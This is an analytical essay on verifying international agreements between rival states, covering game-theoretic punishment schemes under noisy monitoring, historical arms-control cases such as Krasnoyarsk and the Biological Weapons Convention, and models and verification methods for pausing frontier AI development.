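| 2 | 17.1 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 16.1 | 1.57 |
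| 5 | 14.6 | 2.15 |
| Forever (grim trigger) | 10.5 | 3.79 |

With perfect monitoring, the bargain would be worth 20. Deterring cheating takes two rounds of punishment. The grim trigger also deters cheating, but it loses almost half the value because an honest pair can expect a false alarm within about ten rounds. When δ is 0.76, two rounds are not quite enough and the states need three.

Longer punishments cannot make up for an alarm that distinguishes poorly between honest and dishonest states. If honest conduct set off the alarm 30 percent of the time instead of 10, even the grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently, would fail at a discount factor (δ) of 0.9. An alarm that sounded equally often for honest and dishonest states would not deter violations at all.

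If the rule works, both states comply, so every alarm is false, and both governments know this. They must still stop sharing for two years after an alarm, because a state that expects every alarm to be forgiven will cheat. A minister would have trouble defending this policy in public, and both governments would be tempted to resume sharing early. The same temptation undermines the grim trigger when the two sides can talk.

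Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti (1990) developed the general theory in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*. They split the value of any equilibrium into today's payoff and the future that follows each possible signal, and showed that the best equilibria need only the most and least favourable futures. In the example, the states could draw lots after each alarm and end the bargain for good about 16 percent of the time. The bargain would then be worth 17.5, slightly more than with a fixed two-round punishment, which is a little harsher than necessary. No government would settle a treaty by lottery, but 17.5 is the most that any scheme treating both states alike in every round can achieve with this alarm.

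The states can exceed that ceiling if the alarm also shows which of them is under suspicion. The suspect can then share for one round while the other withholds. Farrell and Maskin's work suggests this kind of punishment, which compensates the other side. If each state has its own alarm with the same error rates, and two alarms at once cancel out, the bargain is worth about 18.5 to each. Less is lost because one side keeps sharing its methods during the punishment. But the deterrent is weak, since the expected penalty is only about 6 percent larger than the gain from cheating. An honest state would also have to hand over a year's work in response to an accusation it knows is false.

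### Copying, forgiving and making amends

Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose a budget dispute stops B's delivery one year. A withholds the next year in reply. B, which has gone back to sharing, sees A withhold and does the same the year after. They then take turns punishing each other, and each averages a payoff of 1 a round instead of 2 until another accident breaks the pattern. That accident may just as easily leave both withholding as sharing.

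Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared three ways to repair cooperation after an error. Generous tit-for-tat sometimes shares even after the rival has withheld. Contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment for its own mistake without retaliating. Pavlov changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. In their tournaments and simulations, generosity was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors, while contrition restored cooperation even faster against players that had. Pavlov did not perform reliably.

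The choice between generosity and contrition depends on who knows about the mistake. B knows that its own budget dispute delayed the delivery, so it can forgo retaliation and send the next batch while A withholds. If A's analysts instead misread a satellite image, B has done nothing to be contrite about and A believes its punishment is justified, so only generosity breaks the cycle. In Bendor, Kramer and Stout's (1991) tournament with noisy monitoring, tit-for-tat performed poorly, and strategies that cooperated more than their partners did were quite effective.

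As with worthless files, if each punishment lasts one round and δ is 0.9, A must punish at least 37 percent of violations to deter B, so it can overlook up to 63 percent. If δ is 0.76, it can overlook up to 56 percent. A should not tell B which violations it will overlook, because B would then commit those.

#### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people cope with such errors. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each player's chosen move with probability 1/8. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's. Cooperating gave the partner a benefit of 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times its cost. In the running example,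 that ratio is 3.

The researchers looked mainly at the last four games of each session, after players had gained some experience. At the lowest ratio, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium, players cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. At the other three ratios, they cooperated in 49, 61 and 59 percent.

Players were slow to punish. At the three higher ratios, those who had seen only cooperation kept cooperating 63 to 67 percent of the time after their partner's first defection. In a version without errors, at the highest ratio, they did so 42 percent of the time. Many said afterward that they had assumed the first defection was an accident. Players who had begun to punish went back to cooperating in 18 to 33 percent of the rounds in which they could.

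The patient players also earned more in simulations that played each strategy against the estimated mix of strategies. The figures below are for the highest ratio.

| Strategy | Estimated share of players | Expected points per game |
|---|---|---|
| Punish after two defections in a row | 20% | 29.7 |
| Tit-for-tat | 7% | 29.0 |
| Grim trigger | 4% | 24.0 |
| Always defect | 23% | 21.0 |

At the lowest ratio, the order reversed, and players who always defected did best. Leniency therefore helps only when both sides gain a good deal from the bargain.

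A rival that knows A will always forgive a single violation can cheat every other year and never be punished. Fudenberg and colleagues found that hardly anyone did this in their experiment. A strategy of defecting first and being lenient afterward would have earned more than any strategy players used, but only by 0.2 percent at the highest ratio. I expect a defence ministry with a staff of analysts would be less likely to overlook the opportunity. The errors in the experiment also changed the moves players made, and players saw their partner's final move correctly, so it is better evidence about accidents than about faulty intelligence. FORRT's replication atlas records a single attempt to replicate the study, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, and that attempt succeeded.

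### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both sides met privately at least twice a year to discuss ambiguous conduct and other questions of compliance. In its first years the commission settled several minor disputes. The Soviet Union objected that shelters over American missile silos hid them from its satellites, and the United States eventually changed the shelters. The United States objected that the Soviet Union seemed to be testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, and the activity soon stopped. Neither government had to admit a violation or give up much by changing its conduct.

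A much harder case followed in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide a nationwide missile defence. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Siberia. Moscow replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American officials pointed out that it closely resembled Soviet early-warning radars elsewhere.

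The commission could not settle the matter, because the dispute was about the radar's purpose and more photographs would only have confirmed its position and shape, which nobody disputed. The Reagan administration told Congress in January 1984 that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later called it a violation without qualification. In September 1987 Moscow let three members of Congress walk around the unfinished site. They thought it unlikely that the radar was meant to direct a missile defence, which eased the worst fear, but its location was still illegal. Moscow then suspended construction.

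Washington meanwhile stayed in the ABM Treaty, but it repeatedly raised the issue of the radar and refused to conclude a new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty. Later Soviet accounts suggest that planners chose the inland site largely because building in the far north would have cost more. If so, the violation was deliberate, but its purpose was less threatening than many in Washington had feared.

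The United States could wait six years because a single unfinished radar at Krasnoyarsk gave the Soviet Union no usable missile defence. A working defence would have needed many more radars and interceptors, all visible from space. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 START verification assessment that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. At Krasnoyarsk, information was easy to collect and countermeasures could wait, so the two governments had years to argue about whether the radar mattered strategically.

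A and B could have a similar commission, but its procedure should reflect that a single alarm is weak evidence. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is cheating, and the alarm has the error rates used above. One alarm raises that chance to 36 percent, a second independent alarm raises it to 74 percent, and a third to 93 percent. The second alarm adds much less if it comes from the same sensor, or from analysts who have read the first report.

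A can respond in steps as its suspicion grows. After the first alarm, it could hold back the next delivery and ask B for an explanation within 30 days. A conditional transfer is in itself a net loss to A, so A avoids that loss while it waits, and it can still send the delivery if the explanation is good. A visit or a joint test could follow. A should require stronger evidence before it resumes dangerous development, because B will react to that step and A may be unable to reverse it.

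### A pause that leaves less time to react

An AI agreement may not allow years for such steps. In November 2026, the economist Gan modelled how much time two rival countries would have if they paused frontier development. In the model, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research, and their computing power keeps growing. A country that breaks the pause in its second year can therefore advance faster than one that breaks it in the first week, even though the gap between the two countries has not changed.

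In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind. Initially, about 81 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, or picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Because computing power doubles every six months and research capacity every year, a secret programme could catch up in 8.6 months by month 12 of the pause, and in 5.7 months by month 24.

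Gan then asks whether each country would both keep the agreement and pay to monitor it. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country caught in time also gets 1.0, because both then race. Each country therefore complies if its chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.

Monitoring produces findings at random times, and the countries pay for the average rate. With a shorter response window, they need a higher rate to keep the same 32 percent chance of a finding within the window. Each country gains 1.5 by complying instead of racing, so it will pay up to 1.5 for monitoring.

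| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 each country would do better in an open race, where its payoff is 1.0. Monitoring stops being worthwhile to either country at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, although it could still deter cheating after that.

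The table below changes one input at a time, so the gains do not add up.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the countries can sustain cooperation |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
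| The leader's catch-out time also shrinks with computing power | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never |

The example assumes a 36-month pause. Month 31.8 is also when a secret programme could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, so Gan's game does not apply after that.

#### Why matched safety research helps

Under matched safety research, both countries commit to the same safety work, and the follower's safety knowledge keeps up with the leader's. This makes complying safer, though it does not slow a secret programme. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the chance of a global catastrophe is 1.6 percent with matched research and 2.3 percent without, a reduction of about a third. Applying that reduction to the risk in his game raises the payoff from mutual compliance from 2.5 to about 2.6. Breaking out then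 becomes slightly less attractive, and each country is willing to spend more on monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 months to 5.44.

The result depends on Gan's assumption that the safety benefit disappears if the agreement breaks down, because the follower goes back to its own programme. In practice B would keep whatever A had taught it, so a race would become safer too. Gan does not calculate this case, but it can be worked out from his formulas. If the same one-third cut also applied to a breakout and to a race, the shortest workable window would be 12.6 months. The window is only 12 months long on the first day, so the agreement would never begin. If half the cut carried over, cooperation would end around month 13, earlier than with no matched research.

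The same difficulty arose when A's methods made B's own rushing less dangerous. Matched research extends the agreement if it mostly concerns the systems both countries keep running during the pause. Research on general methods for making faster development safe could shorten the agreement.

#### What the dates leave out

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and calls the results conditional boundaries, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. He also assumes that the advantage passes to the follower as soon as it overtakes the frozen leader. In his simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes a leader that waits out the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first. The dates therefore matter if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a state could use it in a war.

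The threat to restart the race also has to be credible. The risks in the game are milder than in the scenario it is based on, where racing carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. Its threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race survivable, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4. If racing carries only around a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, there is so little to gain from complying that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

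In Gan's model, every finding of a violation is true, which is the largest gap for anyone worried about mistaken suspicion. If there were a one-in-ten chance that a false finding would push two honest countries back into the race, complying would be worth 2.35 instead of 2.5. By Gan's formulas, the shortest workable window would then rise to 9.8 months, and cooperation would end around month 8 instead of month 18.9. Gan also leaves out repeated renewals, which he thinks could make agreement easier.

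### Whether Plan A could last five years

The most detailed proposal for such a pause is Plan A, set out in *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. The group describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and research is open.

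A five-year pause is far longer than the three years in Gan's main example. He also tries a 72-month pause with slower AI progress, but cooperation still ends around month 19 without matched safety research. If his catch-up calculation is extended to the last months of a 60-month pause, the window shrinks to a little over one month. The countries would then keep paying for monitoring only if its cost fell to about a sixth of his baseline. If restarting took even a month, they would stop paying at almost any price. These figures are rough, partly because his example freezes development at an earlier stage than Plan A would.

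They also assume that a secret programme can use all of the follower's computing power, which Plan A aims to prevent. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the follower's chips, a covert project could use only the remaining 1 percent.

In Gan's model, research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so a project with 1 percent of the chips has a tenth of the capacity. Since capacity doubles every year, the project is about 40 months behind. Cooperation would then last until about month 59, and by that time the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. If a tenth of the chips went undeclared, the limit would be about month 39. Counting chips therefore matters more to Plan A than almost any other part of the inspection system. Limiting the production of new chips would also help, because the window shrinks only as computing power grows.

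A government could also break out openly in the fifth year by expelling the inspectors and using its declared data centres at full capacity. The other side would know at once, but it would have only about a month to restart its own research. Each country would need to keep staff and plans ready for a restart throughout the pause, and its rival might mistake those preparations for a breakout.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* calls the deal "trustless", meaning that neither side could defect even if it wanted to. The protection appears weaker in Gan's model. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, a country that tried one anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would be willing to pay for.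 A leader who misjudges the odds, or cares less about the race than Gan assumes, might still try. The plan could offer more protection if counting chips turns out to be much cheaper than in Gan's baseline.

Once A publishes its safety methods, it cannot withhold them from B after a violation, so its only remaining penalty is to resume racing. That is a severe response to an ambiguous alarm, and a government might hesitate to use it until it was too late. A could keep a smaller penalty by publishing its general findings but supplying test scenes and engineers' help only while B complies. Openness would also bring the two countries closer in capability. In Gan's example, two equal rivals can sustain cooperation until month 12.4 if a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, but not at all if it is six months.

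Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that better inspection would not settle who keeps the lead. He thinks Washington would refuse Plan A because it offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. Gan's calculations support part of this objection. If the leader expects to hold 55 percent of control after a race instead of half, the follower gains less by complying, and cooperation ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. The follower would have this reason to leave even if inspectors counted every chip correctly.

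## What survives when compliance cannot be verified

Inspectors can count chips, but they can hardly count the strikes an officer approved without reviewing them. The alarm used earlier to compare punishments sounded in 10 percent of honest rounds and 50 percent of rounds with cheating. For conduct inside a rival's armed forces, the rate in rounds with cheating could be much closer to 10 percent.

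### An alarm that carries no information

Suppose the alarm sounds 10 percent of the time whatever B does. If B sends a worthless file, it gains 1 and is no more likely to be punished. A longer punishment doesn't help, because it falls on an honest B just as often. Waiting for more evidence doesn't help either. If A starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that B is cheating, it should think the same after ten alarms.

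A therefore can't make its sharing depend on B's conduct, and each state does what it would have done without a bargain. A still shares the methods for which the benefit it gets back, e, exceeds what it loses by sharing them, k. It withholds the rest, and B holds back only where rushing would hurt B itself. *The IAEA Solution* likewise argues that a state with no expectations about its rival's behaviour can't make an agreement that depends on that behaviour.

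A weak signal is far better than none. Under the grim trigger, with δ at 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the bargain is worth 10.5 to each state, or 9.5 after one round of discounting. Since a cheat gains 1, the bargain holds if cheating raises the chance of an alarm by at least 1/9.5, or about 10.6 percentage points. Cheating must therefore set off the alarm at least 21 percent of the time, so A could miss nearly four in five violations and still deter B.

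| Alarm rate when both comply | Lowest alarm rate under cheating that deters | Value of the bargain to each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 10% | 21% | 10.5 |
| 30% | 51% | 5.4 |
| 50% | 81% | 3.6 |
| Above 63% | No rate is high enough | – |

Each extra percentage point of false alarms raises the requirement by 1.5 points and makes the bargain worth less to honest states.

### Secret research and hidden discoveries

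A state can sometimes infer a rival's hidden conduct from the results. In the basic bargain of *The IAEA Solution*, the follower does no research and the leader shares older discoveries. Stafford and Trager extend the model in two ways, and in each, one state cannot see what the other is doing.

In the first extension, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's technology. If the research goes well, the follower may reach transformative AI first. If it goes badly, the transfers keep the follower from falling further behind than it was at the start. But the follower can't make much use of a secret discovery, because the leader would notice. Secret research also causes failures at the same rate as open research, and any failure reveals the cheating to the leader, which ends the deal.

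Stafford and Trager find numerically that the bargain sometimes survives, for instance if transformative AI is many periods away or if failures are very likely or very harmful. For some parameter values, the follower would stay honest even if nobody could catch it cheating, since it gets the leader's basic discoveries anyway and saves the expense of its own research. For others, the follower gains from secret research, and a leader that foresees this shares nothing.

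Failures can therefore expose a rival's secret research, so sharing methods that prevent failures also makes violations harder to detect. In the earlier numerical example, the leader takes 25 periods on average to reach transformative AI. If secret research caused a failure in one period out of ten, the chance of exposure within 25 periods would be 93 percent. If a method from the leader halved the failure rate, that chance would fall to 72 percent.

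In the second extension, the follower can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so it can't demand a transfer for each discovery. Instead, the leader shares one unit every K periods, and the deal ends if it misses a date. The follower can easily check this schedule, but the gap between the two states now varies, because the leader may make several discoveries between dates or none. If the gap closes completely, the leader has nothing left to share, and the follower can't tell whether the leader missed the transfer for that reason or chose to withhold it.

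In the numerical analysis, this bargain can also work if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate, and each has a small enough chance of bringing transformative AI. It looks fragile when only a narrow range of gaps is acceptable. For example, if the leader has a 40 percent chance of a discovery each period and transfers happen every third period, it makes exactly one discovery between transfers only 43 percent of the time.

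Hidden conduct is somewhat less worrying than it sounds, for two practical reasons. A leader that hides a discovery usually has to forgo the products it could build with it, and large-scale cheating requires hiring and equipment that a rival would probably see. Both arguments are weaker for military software, which earns nothing on the market and which a small team can sometimes change. In each extension, only one state is unable to observe the other's conduct, so the results don't cover a race in which the follower hides research while the leader hides discoveries.

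### How long a capability can stay hidden

In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, a firm's new capability becomes visible, and starts to earn profit and create risk, only when the firm deploys it after a fixed lag. A firm that stops pacing can therefore race for the whole lag before its rival knows. By the time the rival responds, the cheating firm has a lead that it will keep as long as both go on racing.

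A longer lag in detecting cheating makes cheating more attractive, but whether this ends joint pacing depends on the danger. If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain joint pacing at any lag. If it is high enough, they can sustain it at every lag, because a firm loses by racing against a rival that keeps pacing, even if the rival never finds out. Between these levels, they can sustain it only up to a maximum lag.

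The table applies their formula to the profit and safety figures from their earlier example. For simplicity, the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The model's time units don't correspond to calendar time, so the last column compares the lag with the average wait for a disaster.

| Rate of disaster | Longest lag that still allows pacing | As a share of the average wait for a disaster |
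|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 55% |
| Above 1 | Any lag | – |

Near the lower boundary, even a short period of secrecy ends cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by hosting an evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. A state could do the same with its national laboratories, but it would give a rival an early view of its strongest systems, and the model does not account for the harm this could cause. Unlike a product's release, a weapon's first open use may also decide the contest, leaving no time for the response that deters firms from cheating.

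### Why a state may refuse to be watched

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is being monitored. In their model, one state might arm in secret, and the other might attack or arm in response. They can avoid both by making a deal, and the first state can allow monitoring to show that it is complying. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

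Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The suspected state could accept enough monitoring to remove the temptation, and it would never need to become perfectly transparent. So fear of cheating alone doesn't explain why arms control fails.

The running example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose that without inspectors the alarm sounds 10 percent of the time whether or not anyone cheats, so inspections must add at least 10.6 percentage points to the alarm rate under cheating. Suppose also that each ten points added reveals enough about B's weapons for A to make a one-time gain of 8 by giving up the bargain. The bargain is worth 10.5 to A, so A keeps it as long as inspections add no more than about 13 points. Both states are therefore satisfied only if inspections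 add between 10.6 and about 13 points. If each ten points were worth 12 to A, the upper limit would drop below 9 points, and no level of inspection would work.

Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in several real negotiations:

- **Iraq, 1991–2003.** Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. The same office guarded him, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed those inspections, and many American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons that no longer existed.
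- **The 1920s and 1930s.** The great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and aircraft. Britain resisted the necessary inspections partly because they would have shown France how little it had in its stores.
- **The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.** American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed inspectors at far fewer sites. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

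The treaty with the sensor is the most useful precedent because its negotiators redesigned the inspection instead of waiting for more trust. One weakness in the evidence is that Coe and Vaynman infer how severe the conflict was largely from what officials said about it, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can always cite secrecy.

Their argument also bears on pauses in AI development. Gan counts the resources monitoring uses but not the secrets it exposes. If that exposure lowered each country's payoff by another 0.3 in his example, whether or not the country complied, then by his formulas cooperation would end around month 12 instead of month 18.9.

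Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can open the way to arms control. States that had relied on informal understandings then tend to make lightly monitored agreements, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive verification. On that account, two AI rivals that have so far expected deception from each other would be candidates for intensive inspection.

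### What an inspector would learn from a targeting model

Coe and Vaynman list the features that make the conflict severe, and military AI has most of them. The thing to be limited is small, quick to change, very similar to civilian products, and kept on military bases next to other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that states don't want restrictions on a military technology to limit its valuable civilian uses.

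Suppose B promises that no system will fire a certain missile without an operator's command. To check this, A's inspectors would want to read the code that connects the targeting software to the launcher, but they could also learn from it how to jam the link. If they ran A's test scenes on B's software to see whether B had fixed its errors, they would find out which decoys and weather still fool it. A missile still works after inspectors measure it, but once A knows the blind spots of B's model, the model may be useless until B retrains it.

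The test data are just as sensitive. B's images of A's aircraft show what B's sensors can see and which aircraft B has been following. Giving A a copy of the model would be worse, because A could attack it millions of times in private to find a pattern that always works. An inspector could also carry a model away on a disk, which isn't possible with a warhead.

Even a yes-or-no test result leaks some information. Suppose B's software runs in a sealed machine that reports only whether it passed. If A can choose the test scenes, twenty results can distinguish about a million possibilities. To limit the leak, A and B would need to agree on the scenes in advance and cap how often A can run the test.

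### Checking AI commitments without exposing secrets

Researchers have tried to design checks that reveal compliance and little else. The broadest survey is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. They write that an inspecting state has to confirm both that the other state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that the other state has no undeclared uses.

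Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices that tap the data passing between chips or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They think that states could eventually become confident in this system. But they expect the technical layers to remain open to evasion until much more research is done, and they don't know how well the layers that rely on people would work.

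A secure enclave is a sealed part of a chip that can attest to which program it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates enclaves on AI chips as needing more research before governments could rely on them. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Google and Amazon sell enclaves, but their main services for running AI models don't offer this attestation to customers. Both states would also have to trust the chip's maker, which would be hard for China if the maker were American.

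A zero-knowledge proof does not require that trust. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct and can keep the private inputs hidden. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes such proofs as hardware-independent but computationally intensive. Methods that need less computation, such as repeating part of a training run, give only statistical assurance.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking, but the design is schematic. Tracking where chips are is closer to use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates one tracking method as highly effective and not invasive. This method works out a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply to trusted servers. Export enforcers don't use it yet, but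 they could with existing technology, and doing so would serve as a trial for later treaties.

| Method | What it could show | Main weakness | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclaves | Which program ran on a chip | Both sides must trust the chip's maker | On sale, but not ready for treaties |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a stated computation was correct | Expensive to produce | Costly |
| Recording a data centre's traffic | Whether outside traffic matches declarations | Both sides must trust the device | Schematic design |
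| Timing a chip's replies | Where the chip is | Doesn't show what it computes | Usable with existing technology |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of violation | Depends on how loyal the cheats' staff are | Ready, effect unclear |

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about the near term because physical access, such as inspecting data centres, can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But Coe and Vaynman expect states to refuse this kind of access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to verify and enforce limits on chips, but it assesses only whether they are technically feasible and leaves out sovereignty.

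None of these methods would let A verify whether B's officers really decide each strike. Baker and colleagues deal with projects that use thousands of chips for months, while a targeting model can run on a single aircraft. An enclave might prove that a model passed a test, but A would still have to know that B had loaded that model into the aircraft. For now, these methods are better suited to a bargain about large training runs than to one about conduct on a patrol.

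### A ban on germ weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when states make a serious promise they can't verify. Britain presented a draft treaty with on-site verification in July 1969. That November, President Nixon ended the American offensive programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. As Milton Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed the on-site verification provisions and a ban on research from the final text, which states signed in April 1972.

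The Soviet Union was massively expanding its own programme at that time, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme had begun in the 1920s and continued under Russia at least into the 1990s. Much of it ran inside Biopreparat, which passed for a civilian research organisation. Western governments learned its scale mainly from two senior defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

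Before that, they had evidence from a 1979 accident, in which anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. In Stafford and Trager's first extension, this kind of failure ends the bargain. But the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and for years some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. An accident can serve as a warning only if the other side can tell what caused it.

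The secrecy also hurt the country that complied. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes the work of historians who say Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. American intelligence may have encouraged the belief by spreading false stories. Moscow's alarm was therefore close to the useless one described above, because American compliance looked much like cheating. The mistake may have enlarged the Soviet programme, but it can't explain all of it, because the programme was decades older.

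In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information every year, and in 1991 they widened the exchange to cover past weapons programmes. No inspector checks the annual returns, and for most of the scheme's history fewer than half the members submitted one in a given year. Soviet returns in the late 1980s omitted the country's offensive programme. Russia admitted to it in 1992, in a declaration that the United States and Britain considered incomplete. The returns can make an honest state's laboratories look less suspicious, but a state can also submit them while hiding a weapons programme.

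Members later spent more than six years negotiating a verification protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that the inspections would endanger defence and business secrets without reliably catching cheats. If both objections were right, no level of inspection would have met both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements.

The Biological Weapons Convention still exists, and most members probably comply because they don't want biological weapons. The United States, for example, had given them up more than two years before it signed. When monitoring is useless, restraint is likely to survive only where states would have shown it anyway.

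### The nuclear reductions of 1991

The United States and the Soviet Union did much better with a pair of promises in the autumn of 1991, neither of which provided for inspections. On 27 September, five weeks after the failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 missile warheads. It would also take nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar promises to destroy nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and to remove short-range weapons from ships.

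Much of this happened quickly. By mid-1992 the United States had completed its withdrawals, and Moscow had moved the short-range warheads stationed in the other former Soviet republics to Russia. A treaty with inspections would have taken years, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months.

The promises worked mainly because each side wanted to keep the ones it had made. Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, so American shells with a range of a few dozen kilometres would have exploded on the territory of friendly countries. Moscow was losing control of republics where it kept thousands of warheads. The United States also gained directly from every Soviet warhead that went into safer storage. In the running example's terms, these were mostly steps with e above k. The exchange mattered because each leader could show critics at home that the other was acting too.

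The reductions that could not be observed are still in dispute. Outside estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range warheads in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to more than 20,000, so outsiders could not tell exactly how many Russia had to destroy. Russia later reported that it had nearly finished, but American officials complained that it had not kept all its promises. Because the reductions were informal, the two sides had no procedure for settling the disagreement. By most estimates, Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 of these warheads.

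Formal verification doesn't always last either. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, a year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A state that plans to rely on inspections should therefore decide what it would keep doing if they stopped.

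### Choosing what to share without verification

The simplest fallback is to share only what is worth sharing unconditionally. This covers general test principles, warnings about a newly found type of failure, and devices like the coded locks of the 1960s. A can often make a method worth sharing unconditionally by removing part of it. Suppose A removes the missile images from its library and keeps the scenes with airliners and fog. If that lowers k from 2 to 0.8 and e from 1 to 0.9, A gains only 0.1 by sending the smaller library, but it gains this whatever B does.

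A can also share safety methods whose use it can observe. Most safety methods are hidden in the rival's software, but some change how its systems behave in public. For example, A and B could agree on a collision-avoidance routine for uncrewed aircraft, which A would see at work whenever their aircraft met. Suppose an aircraft with the routine still comes too close in 10 percent of meetings because of wind or pilot error, and one without it does so in 50 percent. A single meeting is then weak evidence of whether B uses the routine, with the same odds as in the original alarm.

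But suppose there are twenty independent meetings a year, and A treats six or more close approaches as an alarm. An honest B would set off the alarm in about 1 year out of 100, and a cheating B in about 98 out of 100. With an alarm this accurate, suspending sharing for one year is enough to deter cheating in the running example, and the bargain is worth 19.8 of the possible 20. The method works only for conduct that A can observe at those meetings. B could avoid close approaches to A's ships and still build an autonomous strike system at home, so A should ask in return only for conduct it can observe in the same way.

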